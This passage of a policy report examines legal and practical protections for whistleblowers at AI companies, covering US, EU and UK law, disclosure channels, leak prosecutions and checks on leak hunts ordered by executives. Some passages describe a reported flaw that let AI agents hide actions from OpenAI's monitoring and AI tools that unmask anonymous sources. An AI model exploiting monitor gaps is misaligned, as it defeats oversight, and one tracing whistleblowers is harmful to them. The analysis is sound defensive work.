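The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, where 22 groups urged the chairman, Bill Cassidy, to take it up, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, as Sayidali and colleagues report. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending on November 5. If it does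 not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Senate that the Democrats will control.

On September 29, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a second Pentagon measure, a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and limit insider threats, and recertify the information at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). If it passed and Grassley's bill didn't, AI companies would have a new federal reason to watch their staff, while employees would still have no federal protection written for them.

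### Attempts to override state law

The researcher's strongest protections come from California, and for a year the federal government has been trying to weaken state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already displaces some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute.

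The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft it came from would ban state rules for three years, and that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The bill would not change generally applicable state law.

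Whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas, so California's ban on retaliation might survive, but it would protect less. Much of what an ordinary employee can report under SB 53 is a breach of its transparency and incident-reporting rules. If those rules disappeared, she would need to cite another law. The older section 1102.5 is generally applicable and would probably survive.

Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is reworking it so that it overrides only state laws weaker than its own, and she may go ahead without her Republican partner, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In Utah, a Republican state legislator plans to bring back a proposal he withdrew earlier this year that would protect AI employees who disclose problems, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith,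 2026).

### The same researcher in Munich

Suppose an employee in a company's Munich office sends evidence of wrongdoing to the European authorities. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the company to have a legal basis for opening her messages. Her consent would rarely be enough, because an employee can hardly refuse her employer freely. The company would have to show that reading the messages was necessary for a legitimate purpose and that her interests did not outweigh it. German law also requires an employer who processes staff data to uncover a crime to have documented grounds for suspecting the person concerned.

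The leading European decision on employers reading staff messages concerned Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer. His employer had him open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers, recorded his messages on it for about a week in 2007, and dismissed him for personal use. The transcript ran to 45 pages and included messages to his brother and his fiancée. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life, and it listed what national courts must examine in such cases. Here is how that list applies to the researcher.

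| What a court must ask | The researcher's case |
|---|---|
| Did the employer clearly warn her, in advance, that it might monitor her? | Perhaps, in the staff policy |
| How much did it read, for how long, and how many people saw the results? | All her messages for a year, which is a great deal |
| Did it have good reasons, and better ones for reading content than for checking traffic? | Protecting secrets is a good reason, if it was the real one |
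| Could it have used a less intrusive method? | Probably. It could have started with the log for the two files |
| What did the monitoring lead to? | She lost her job |
| Did she have safeguards against abuse? | Few, if the chief executive directed the search |

She would have a good claim. But the ruling came ten years after Bărbulescu's dismissal, and he received part of his legal costs and no damages. The court has been more tolerant when an employer has a specific suspicion. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), it accepted ten days of hidden cameras at a supermarket whose managers had good reason to suspect staff of theft. A company that knows a confidential file has been taken would cite that case.

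Fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In 2020 Hamburg's data-protection authority fined the clothing chain H&M €35.3 million because managers at its Nuremberg service centre had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs.

In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer's purpose, so a leak-finding AI tool would qualify. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The employer must also consult the council before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void. These protections apply only where staff have elected a council, and at many young technology firms they never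 have.

In Germany, employers can sometimes use evidence from unlawful monitoring in court. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court refused to consider evidence from a keylogger that an employer had installed without any specific suspicion. But in 2023 it allowed video from an openly installed camera to support a dismissal, even if the employer had broken data-protection rules by keeping the footage.

### The duty to keep her name secret

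Under the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, anyone who receives a report, inside a company or at an authority, may not reveal the whistleblower's identity beyond the staff who handle the report unless the whistleblower explicitly agrees. The same rule covers any detail from which someone could work out who the whistleblower is. Disclosure is allowed where the law requires it for an official investigation or court proceedings, but the authority must normally warn the whistleblower first. Member states have to punish breaches. In Germany the fine can reach €50,000 for an individual, and in Ireland a person who reveals a whistleblower's name can go to prison for up to two years.

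The duty of confidentiality binds those who handle the report. It doesn't clearly forbid an employer that never received the report from searching its own logs for the person who made it. The whistleblower would then rely on the GDPR and the Directive's ban on retaliation, and the employer might be able to say it was looking for a leaker.

The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, and since August 2, 2026 it has covered the EU's AI Act. Before then, an employee who reported a breach of the Act had to fit the report under another field, such as product safety. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public security and to "society as a whole", which fits a power grab much better than California's list does. But the Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the market, so it might not cover a model that the chief executive used only inside the company.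 German law would fill that gap because it protects reports of any crime.

European rules also protect people who go to the press more than US rules do. The Directive protects people who publish information if an authority has failed to act on their report, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer. In February 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg who had given a journalist confidential tax documents. A Luxembourg court had fined him €1,000, and the European court awarded him €15,000 in damages. The EU's trade-secret rules also have an exception for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest and, unlike the US rules, don't require the recipient to be an official or a lawyer.

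### In London

The UK left the EU before the Directive's deadline and never adopted it. The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe they are revealing a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or the concealment of any of these. These categories would cover a covert power grab. Contract terms that forbid such reports are void, and compensation has no upper limit. A dismissed whistleblower who applies within seven days of dismissal can ask a tribunal to keep her on the payroll until the hearing.

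The UK kept the GDPR's main principles and is still bound by the *Bărbulescu* ruling, but outside finance, British employers have no general duty to keep a whistleblower's name secret. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, twice asked the bank's security team to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticizing someone he had hired, but the team failed. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 under rules for senior bankers, and he kept his job. No equivalent rules cover the heads of AI companies, including Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

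### Who must prove what

The rules on proof decide many of these cases, because the employer usually has a stated reason for the dismissal and most of the records. Sayidali and colleagues give an example from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues add that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

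| | California | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company reads her messages | A staff policy is usually enough | It needs a legal ground, proportionate methods and, where there is a works council, the council's agreement to the tool | It needs a legal ground, notice and proportionate methods |
| Before it fires her | Nothing | It must consult the works council, if there is one | Normally a fair procedure, if she has worked there long enough |
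| Protection of her name | The attorney general's hotline must keep it confidential during its first review | Everyone who handles her report must keep it secret | Mostly data-protection law |
| What she must prove | That her report contributed to the dismissal | That she reported and then suffered a disadvantage | That she made a protected report; in her first years, also that it was the main reason |
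| What the company must prove | By "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have fired her anyway | That the dismissal had nothing to do with the report | After those first years, what the real reason was |

California's "clear and convincing" standard favors whistleblowers more than the ordinary standard for civil cases does. Suppose the judge thinks it 60% likely that the company would have fired the researcher for copying an executive's email even if she had reported nothing. The company would win on that point under the ordinary standard but lose under California's, because judges who put a number on "clear and convincing" often choose about 75%.

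A dismissed whistleblower must still connect her report with the dismissal, and the person who signed the letter may never have heard of the report. For example, the chief executive could tell the head of security only that someone had copied his email. In *Royal Mail v. Jhuti* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that if a senior manager hides the real reason for a dismissal behind an invented one, and an honest colleague adopts the invented one, the hidden reason is treated as the reason for the dismissal. The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about a military reservist.

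A researcher needs the leaders' messages to prove a hidden motive, and these are easier to get in the US. An American plaintiff can demand the other side's internal documents before trial, while German courts seldom order a company to search its files for its opponent. The GDPR lets the Munich researcher request a copy of her own personal data, but the company can black out much of it. The American advantage shrinks if the employee signed an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration, as many in the US have. Arbitrators usually allow fewer demands for documents, and the public may never learn what the documents contain.

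Most of these remedies also come too late to help here. Erhart waited seven years for his verdict and Bărbulescu ten for his. If the researcher's chief executive needed three months to finish his plan, the only measures fast enough would be a German works council's earlier refusal to approve the tool, or an order from a judge in California or London restoring her position or pay within weeks. Even with such an order, the company might comply by paying her to stay at home, without access to the training data.

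## How well disclosure channels protect the people who use them

The law mostly helps an employee after she has lost her job. Until then, her best protection is that her employer doesn't know she has spoken. Each disclosure channel she could use conceals different information.

| Channel | What it can hide | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | Her name, from her managers | The report, because the company receives it |
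| Lawyer | Everything she tells him, from everyone | What she opened and copied at work beforehand |
| Regulator's form | Her name and her report, from the company | The regulator's questions, which tell the company that somebody has talked |
| EU AI Office's tool | The same, and her name from the AI Office too | The same |
| Advice service for AI staff | Her question, and her name if she withholds it | Whatever she does with the advice |
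| Encrypted messaging | The message, from her employer and the app's operator | The copies on both phones |
| SecureDrop | Her identity, even from the newsroom | The published story and any document in it |

### Hotlines, regulators and advisers

A hotline protects employees least from their own leaders. Transformer reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's internal channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the employee who made the report. OpenAI had not committed to publishing how often staff used the channels or what came of their reports.

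Employees elsewhere do use hotlines. NAVEX, which runs hotlines for employers, put the 2024 median at about 1.6 reports per 100 employees, slightly more than half of them anonymous. At that rate, a company with 5,000 staff would receive about 80 reports a year. Most would be ordinary personnel complaints, and anonymity may work well for the people who make them. But an unsigned report that two executives buried a safety test would narrow the search for its author to the few people who knew about the test.

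The SEC received 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and its staff have to find the serious warnings among them. Regulators can also expose a source by mistake. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that an SEC lawyer had shown an executive a notebook during an investigation, and the executive recognized the handwriting of the man who had supplied it. A lawyer can reduce this risk by submitting a tip without naming the client. The SEC requires anonymous tipsters to use a lawyer if they want a reward.

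The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has had its own channel since November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to people with a professional connection to the companies that the office supervises. They can report in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names. The inbox helps because investigators often have to drop an anonymous report when they can't question its source.

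The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The whole plot in one of the earlier examples also lasted three months. The Commission doesn't seem to have published how many reports it has received.

An employee could also mistakenly use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* instead of the whistleblower tool. The complaints tool is open to anyone and requires a name and contact details. The whistleblower tool's web address, as listed on the website of Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, includes the word "whistleblower". An employer that logs the addresses its staff visit could see that somebody had opened the page, though not what they wrote there.

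Advice services help earlier, when an employee isn't sure whether what she has seen is wrong. AIWI's service, Third Opinion, lets insiders ask outside experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. This is probably the safest step for someone who has noticed one odd permission, since the question need not mention the company. It is also the least useful for exposing anything, because the experts can judge only what she tells them. AIWI's founder told Transformer that one AI company, which he didn't name, had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

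### Encryption and its limit

Signal encrypts a message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. When a US grand jury demanded a user's records in 2016, Signal's operator could provide only the date the account was created and the date it last connected. The recipient, however, usually knows who the sender is.

SecureDrop is designed to let sources send material to a newsroom without revealing who they are. Newsrooms run the free software on their own servers, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit, maintains it. A source connects through Tor, a network that conceals where a visitor is coming from, and receives a random codename for later visits. Journalists open the submissions on a computer that is never online. A newsroom that cannot identify a source can't be forced to name them. Newsrooms rarely say how many submissions they get or how many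 are useful.

Encrypted disclosure channels protect the message between a source and a journalist, but they don't erase the employer's records of the document or change how few people knew the leaked information. If an engineer leaks a memo that nine people opened, perfect encryption still leaves nine suspects.

### Reality Winner

Reality Winner was a 25-year-old contractor at a National Security Agency site in Georgia. In May 2017 she printed a top-secret report on Russian hacking aimed at US elections and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. She used no encryption, but mailing the report hid her identity from the news site, as SecureDrop, an online system for submitting documents anonymously, is meant to do. The Intercept's *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) says the document arrived "completely anonymously" and that the site did not know who sent it.

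FBI agent Garrick (2017) described in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* how the government found Winner anyway. On May 30 The Intercept contacted the agency about a coming story and gave it a copy of the document. The agency noticed that the pages seemed folded or creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out. An audit showed that six people had printed the report, and a search of their desk computers found that only Winner had exchanged emails with The Intercept. On June 3 an agent questioned her at home, and she admitted leaking the report.

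The contractor's emails with The Intercept had nothing to do with the leak. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*, she had asked for a podcast transcript and received a confirmation. Without the emails, the FBI would have had six people to interview instead of one, still a short list. If one of the other five had written to The Intercept about a podcast, that person might have come under suspicion first.

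The creases narrowed the search from everyone who had read the report to everyone who had printed it. The Intercept had shown the agency the copy to check that it was genuine, as journalists ordinarily do, and later conceded that its handling had fallen short of its own standards. Security researchers also spotted a printer's tracking dots on the published copy, though Garrick's affidavit doesn't mention them. A court sentenced Winner to five years and three months in prison.

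### Signal messages on an unlocked phone

The leak case behind the 2026 search of Hannah Natanson's home is a more direct test of encrypted messaging. The accused systems administrator, Aurelio Perez-Lugones, has been indicted and is presumed innocent. The FBI's account comes from another agent's sworn statement, *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants* (Johnson, 2026).

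On January 8, 2026, agents stopped Perez-Lugones as he arrived home. He agreed to a search of his phone and unlocked it. Agents found Signal messages to Natanson, set to delete after a day, and two files containing classified material. The setting may well have deleted everything older, since agents found no other classified PDFs on the phone. That day's messages were still there, and agents photographed them.

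Johnson also traces the older disclosures by matching five Washington Post articles to reports that Perez-Lugones had allegedly opened or printed one to six days before publication. In one case, Perez-Lugones had pasted a screenshot of a report into a blank document, and his cropping had made one of the report's four bullet points illegible. The article quoted the other three, so the cropping had in effect marked his copy by accident.

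Natanson tried to protect her sources by keeping notes without names on an encrypted drive and labelling her Signal chats by agency. She also asked sources for a picture of their government ID, which was a sensible check against impostors, but any picture left on her phone would identify its sender to anyone who could open the phone. The Dissenter's *Reporter Raided By FBI Lost Contact With Over 1,000 Sources* quotes her as saying that she lost access to more than 1,200 Signal contacts when her devices were seized.

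The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a second judge had stopped the Justice Department from searching the devices itself. Under the earlier ruling, which the department had appealed, the court would search them and hand over whatever was relevant to the leak case. If that holds, it protects the other sources better than it protects Perez-Lugones, but those sources then depend on a judge as well as an app. At a private company, no judge reviews a security team's request that an employee unlock her phone, as the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 found.

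### What AI inside the company changes

A leak-finding tool of the kind OpenAI reportedly built most weakens the protection of channels that end in publication. SecureDrop and Signal get a document to a reporter safely, but investigators can then use the published article as a search query. The NSA needed an audit to identify the six people who had printed the report Reality Winner leaked, but such a tool could produce a similar list from the article alone.

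Unsigned reports sent through hotlines and regulators' forms can still identify the people who wrote them, because models can often recognize a researcher who publishes a lot by her writing style. A hotline run by an outside firm could have a model rewrite each report in neutral language before passing it on, but the facts in the report could still expose her if only four people knew them. Regulators can withhold the text, but the company can still ask its AI which employees knew enough to prompt the regulator's questions.

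Encrypted messaging protects users less when an assistant can read the screen. In 2025 Signal changed its Windows app to block Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly saves screenshots. The block works only as long as the operating system supports it. An employee who reads messages on a laptop managed by her employer is trusting the employer's software, whichever messaging app she uses.

AI monitoring weakens the protection offered by lawyers and advice services least, because AI on the company's systems can't monitor a conversation held elsewhere. The danger is that an employee asks the workplace assistant first because it is quicker than finding a lawyer.

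### Making the response uncertain

All of these channels try to hide the report, but what happens afterwards can give it away. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, models an authority that wants to act on an insider's reports against a wrongdoer. The wrongdoer can't see the reports, but he can see whether the authority acts, and he can threaten to punish the insider if it does.

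Suppose a regulator inspects an AI company only after a report. Five people know the chief executive's secret, and he tells them that he will ruin all five if inspectors arrive. The threat keeps everyone quiet, so the inspectors never come and he never has to carry it out. Now suppose the regulator also inspects in 20% of the years when nobody has reported. About one year in five, the chief executive would have to ruin five accomplices who had stayed quiet, or let everyone see that he was bluffing. He couldn't do either for long if he still needed their help.

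Random inspections also make each inspection weaker evidence that somebody has made a report. The table is based on a 5% chance each year that one of the five people makes a report.

| Chance of inspection without a report | Chance of inspection after a report | Chance that an inspection followed a report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 60% | 14% |
| 20% | 100% | 21% |
| 50% | 100% | 10% |

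In the first row, if he suspects all five equally, each has a 20% chance of being the reporter. In the third row, each has about a 4% chance. The second row gives slightly better cover than the third, but the regulator ignores two warnings in five, which would be terrible if the report concerned a coup. The regulator would do better to follow up every report and inspect more often at random, which is feasible when only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

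So the design could help even where five people know. But if inspectors ask for the data added to the March training run, their request would show that somebody told them. To avoid this, they would need to ask for recent training data at every inspection, including the random ones, and come soon after a report but not suspiciously soon. No regulator seems to inspect AI companies this way now.

The best evidence that this kind of cover changes behaviour comes from the survey of workers in Bangladesh, which Chassang also worked on. But the survey randomized the recorded complaints and not the response to them, and no boss had threatened the workers over an inspection.

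### Sealing a report until a second one arrives

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) addresses the fear of being the only accuser. Its main example is sexual harassment, where one complaint often brings out several more but nobody wants to make the first. In the proposed design, a victim deposits her allegation with a trusted intermediary, who keeps it sealed until someone else deposits one against the same person. The two allegations then go to the authorities together.

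A depositor doesn't know whether she is first or second. The arrangement spares her from reporting alone and makes the pair more credible, because the second accuser can't have copied an allegation she never saw. Ayres and Unkovic would let a depositor report alone at any time but not withdraw her deposit for a year or two, to discourage people from making one just to find out whether anyone else has. Even an unmatched deposit would have some value for the engineer as a dated account, written before her employer had any reason to call her disgruntled.

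The main drawback of an escrow is that a deposited report may never be matched. Ayres and Unkovic describe a Nebraska scheme that let opposing parties in a lawsuit submit sealed settlement offers. It received 252 offers and settled one case. An escrow could also reduce the number of reports if people who would have gone to a regulator wait for a match instead.

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of reporting it directly but a 10% chance of making a sealed deposit, independently of the others.

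| People who know | Chance that at least one reports directly | Chance that at least two make deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 8% |
| 20 | 18% | 61% |

The escrow more than triples the chance of exposure with twenty people but barely helps with five. The chance with five is 8%, and it would fall below 1% if the authorities required three deposits. The escrow could easily do harm if it replaced direct reports. If each of the five had a 5% chance of reporting directly, the chance of at least one report would be 23%, and each person would need an 18% chance of depositing for the escrow to match that.

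A match among five people also does little to conceal who reported. A leader who learns that the authorities acted on two reports can suspect each of the five with 40% confidence. The two reporters have each other's support, which helps in front of a judge, but Ayres and Unkovic themselves expect that an escrow would probably not eliminate unofficial retaliation. They also warn against publishing deposit counts for small groups. A harasser at a law school who sees one new deposit there may infer that someone has accused him, but he could infer almost nothing from one new deposit in a university-wide count.

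A plotter might have a loyal accomplice make a false deposit to expose an honest accomplice. This would backfire under the preferred rules, which send matched reports straight to the authorities, because the loyal accomplice's deposit would complete the match and bring in the inspectors.

*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) raises a theoretical objection to relying on several accusers. It shows that when punishment is severe compared with what the abuser gains, reports can become almost worthless as evidence. Roughly, an abuser who fears two accusers will avoid harming a second person. A real victim then expects to be the only one and hesitates to report, so a report is weak evidence that the abuse happened. The argument applies less to a covert power grab, where all five people know about the same act and one person's knowledge makes it more likely that the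 others know too.

An escrow looks most promising for people who aren't involved in the wrongdoing. One engineer might notice a permission granted at midnight, while another, on a different team, sees that a monitor stopped for an hour. Neither has enough evidence to accuse anybody, and neither knows about the other. Ayres and Unkovic suggest that a "suspicion escrow" could hold such concerns. It would have to look for matches across teams, since Boudreau and colleagues found that harassment victims in Bangladeshi factories were often isolated in their teams. Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers, already offers a digital safe where people can leave a concern until others report a similar one.

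Somebody would have to recognize that the permission and the stopped monitor are related. Ayres and Unkovic thought that deciding whether two allegations were similar enough was perhaps the hardest part of running an escrow, and they were considering complaints that named the same professor. A language model could compare thousands of sealed deposits that name nobody and use different words. It would have to run somewhere that none of the companies controls, and the two engineers would have to trust whoever ran it.

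## Who could check a leak investigation ordered by company leaders

A fourth position would keep the monitoring but change who can direct it. On this view, AI companies do have spies to catch, and the danger to whistleblowers comes from leaders who can order a search of staff records without anyone else's agreement. RAND already recommends that several people approve any full copy of the model weights. A company could apply the same rule to employees' messages, so that nobody, including the chief executive, could search them alone.

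Other industries have already shown what leaders do when nobody stops them.

### Four hunts

In 2005 and 2006 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) searched for a director who was talking to the press, on the orders of its board chair, Patricia Dunn. The company's private investigators posed as directors and journalists to get their phone records from the phone companies. They identified George Keyworth, a director who had spoken to the news site CNET about HP's strategy. A member of HP's security staff had warned that the method was probably illegal. His warning reached the lawyer running the inquiry, who was also HP's director of ethics, but the work continued.

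Dunn later said lawyers had assured her the methods were legal. When she reported the result to the board, another director, Tom Perkins, resigned in protest and pressed HP to disclose why. Dunn lost her post, and California charged her and four others, though a court dismissed the case against her. HP paid $14.5 million to settle the state's civil claims.

The letter that Jes Staley tried to trace at Barclays in 2016 contained allegations about him as well as about the colleague he had hired. *FCA fines Barclays CEO £642,430 over whistleblowing conduct* (Jones, 2018) reports that he said he was trying to protect that colleague. He stopped when staff advised him to, but according to LexBlog he later went back to the bank's security team because he wrongly believed that Barclays had found the allegations baseless and no longer treated the letter as whistleblowing. The board found out early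 in 2017, after an employee raised the matter, and it opened an investigation and told the regulators.

In 2019 eBay's security staff harassed Ina and David Steiner, a Massachusetts couple whose newsletter criticized the company. The chief executive, Devin Wenig, had written to his communications chief that if they were ever going to "take her down", now was the time. The staff sent the couple live cockroaches and a funeral wreath, and followed them. They were partly trying to identify an anonymous critic who commented on the couple's site. Local police traced the campaign to eBay, and the security staff lied to the company's lawyers about it. Seven people pleaded guilty, and the head of the team was sentenced to nearly five years in prison. An inquiry for the board found no evidence that Wenig knew what the team was doing. He left with a large severance payment, and prosecutors did not charge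 him. In 2024 eBay paid a $3 million penalty and agreed to an outside compliance monitor for three years.

In 2022, members of the internal audit department at ByteDance, which owned TikTok, tried to find out who was leaking to reporters. They looked up the IP addresses of two journalists who used the app and checked whether the journalists had been near ByteDance employees, but they found no leakers. TikTok disputed an October Forbes article about the department's plans to track people, but in December ByteDance said an outside law firm had confirmed the misuse of data. Four employees lost their jobs. According to Forbes, the head of the audit department reported to the chief executive, though no public evidence shows that the chief executive ordered the search.

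HP's director of ethics and ByteDance's auditors should have been checks on their companies' leak hunts, but they ran them instead. A director who resigned, an employee who went to the board, the police in a small town, and a reporter with sources inside the company exposed the four hunts. A hunt that a company lawyer quietly refused to allow would never have become a scandal, so these cases don't show how often checks fail. Only Barclays tried to find someone whose letter it had first treated as whistleblowing.

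### Eight checks and the ways round them

The table assumes a chief executive who wants to find the engineer with the buried safety test.

| Check | How he could get round it | What would show that he had |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the board or a committee | Describe the search as a theft inquiry and leave out what the memo says | Briefing papers that never mention the memo's contents |
| Security staff who don't answer to management | Use another department or a private firm | Invoices, or staff records opened by people outside security |
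| Two-person approval | Choose a loyal second person | The same two names on every request, and no refusals |
| Tamper-proof log of searches on staff | Use a tool that the log doesn't cover | A suspect whose name no logged search could have produced |
| Notice to the person searched, afterwards | Keep the inquiry open so that notice never falls due | A growing number of postponed notices |
| Outside audit | Narrow its scope, or have lawyers run the search | The auditor's own list of what it could not see |
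| Written reasons for dismissal | Cite a real but trivial breach | Colleagues who did the same and kept their jobs |
| Ban on searching protected reports | Decide that the report isn't a protected one | Search terms that match a report still under review |

Board approval would be a stronger check if directors had to read the leaked document before they voted. In the engineer's case, the head of security only had to find the source, but a director who read that two executives had hidden a test result would have a reason to ask them about it. At HP, though, the person who ordered the investigation chaired the board, so approval has to come from someone with no stake in the outcome.

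The value of a second or third approver depends almost entirely on who chose them. Suppose an honest approver refuses an improper search half the time, independently of the others. Two honest approvers let 25% of improper searches through, and three let 12.5% through. If the chief executive picks one of the three and that person always agrees, the share rises back to 25%. If the chief executive picks all three and they always agree, every search goes through.

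Logs have gaps even when nobody tampers with them. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the flaw, but the evaluators had not verified this. A company that lets an AI agent search staff messages would need a reliable record of what the agent searched for and who requested the search.

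An audit that samples searches at random will probably miss a rare abuse. If a company runs 400 searches on staff in a year and three are improper, an auditor who examines 40 has about a 27% chance of seeing at least one improper search. If she recognizes an improper search only half the time, her chance of catching one is about 14%. She would do better to examine every search that a senior executive requested and every search on anyone who had recently raised a concern.

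Notifying employees after an investigation would warn a real spy. US wiretap law allows for this: a court must notify the people named in an order within 90 days of its end, unless a judge agrees to a delay. A company could let an outsider decide when to delay notice. But if a detector wrongly flagged 40 people a month, the company would send 40 letters a month telling innocent employees that somebody had looked through their records, which might frighten more people than it reassured.

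Written reasons make it harder to invent a better explanation later. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say they never received any.

Staley's case shows the weakness of a ban on searching protected reports. MinterEllison's *First case brought by the FCA and PRA under the SM&CR* explains that Staley considered the letter to fall outside the whistleblowing policy. The letter claimed to come from a shareholder, and the policy then covered only employees. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks' conduct in the UK, notes that new rules extended protection that September to concerns raised by "any person". This closed one gap, but the person running an investigation can still classify a report as a leak.

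Such a ban also shouldn't make people who have reported something immune from investigation, because a thief could then avoid scrutiny by filing a complaint first. A narrower rule would keep investigators out of the report itself and require an outsider's approval for any other search on its author. Enforcing it would require someone to know who the author was. An independent firm that runs the hotline could keep the names people give it, compare them with the company's search log, and alert a regulator to a match.

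### What AI companies have now

The whistleblowing policy OpenAI published in October 2024 told staff to report to their manager, the personnel department, the legal team or an Integrity Line that accepts anonymous concerns (OpenAI, 2024). Drew reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the company has since revised the policy after criticism. The revised version has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns, and sections on confidentiality, retaliation and reporting to outsiders. None of its headings is about monitoring or leak investigations.

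Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI, it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, and other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public. Staff report anonymously through a tool run by NAVEX, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a company executive. Employees can use the tool from their own devices, which keeps the reports out of the company's logs. An employee who doesn't trust the officer can go to the board instead. By one employee's account, the director who handled such reports when the policy came out was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. That arrangement may work well for most complaints, but it would be a poor one for a complaint about the chief executive.

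Neither Meta nor Alphabet answered Transformer when it asked whether they would publish their policies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, at least three companies reported that their whistleblowing staff can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. These answers are self-reported and don't cover who appoints the whistleblowing staff or who can dismiss them.

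AIWI also warns that internal policies rarely create rights an employee can enforce. It cites research that more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. The great majority of all reports are internal, so that figure doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous.

California's SB 53 adds a legal minimum. Large developers must give covered employees a way to report catastrophic risks anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on its response. The company must pass the reports to its officers and directors at least quarterly, but must withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. The rule is sensible but leaves a gap. If the engineer names only one of the two executives who buried the test, the other can read her report, and the rule doesn't bar him from asking security who opened the memo.

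OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can order the company to halt a model's release. California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI when they let it restructure in 2025. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the agreements, requires directors to consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. It is unclear whether a leak investigation counts as a security decision, and a chief executive could call it a personnel matter.

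Leading AI companies agreed to independent evaluation in the White House accord of September 2026. The accord is one page long and did not set out how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The Associated Press reported that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

No AI company seems to have published a rule that limits monitoring of staff who report concerns. The confidentiality section of a company's policy may well promise not to trace anonymous reports made through its own hotline, but that promise would not cover a search for the person who prompted a regulator's questions or a newspaper story.

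### What embedded evaluators may see

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside safety assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Evaluators could do the outside audit in the table, since they already work there and their job is to question what the company tells them.

Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October 2026. The terms below come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those for the agreements OpenAI signed in November come from thezvi.

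| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR employees with company laptops and office space | Separate short projects; Apollo Research has six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | What each project needs; no access to Slack |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope |
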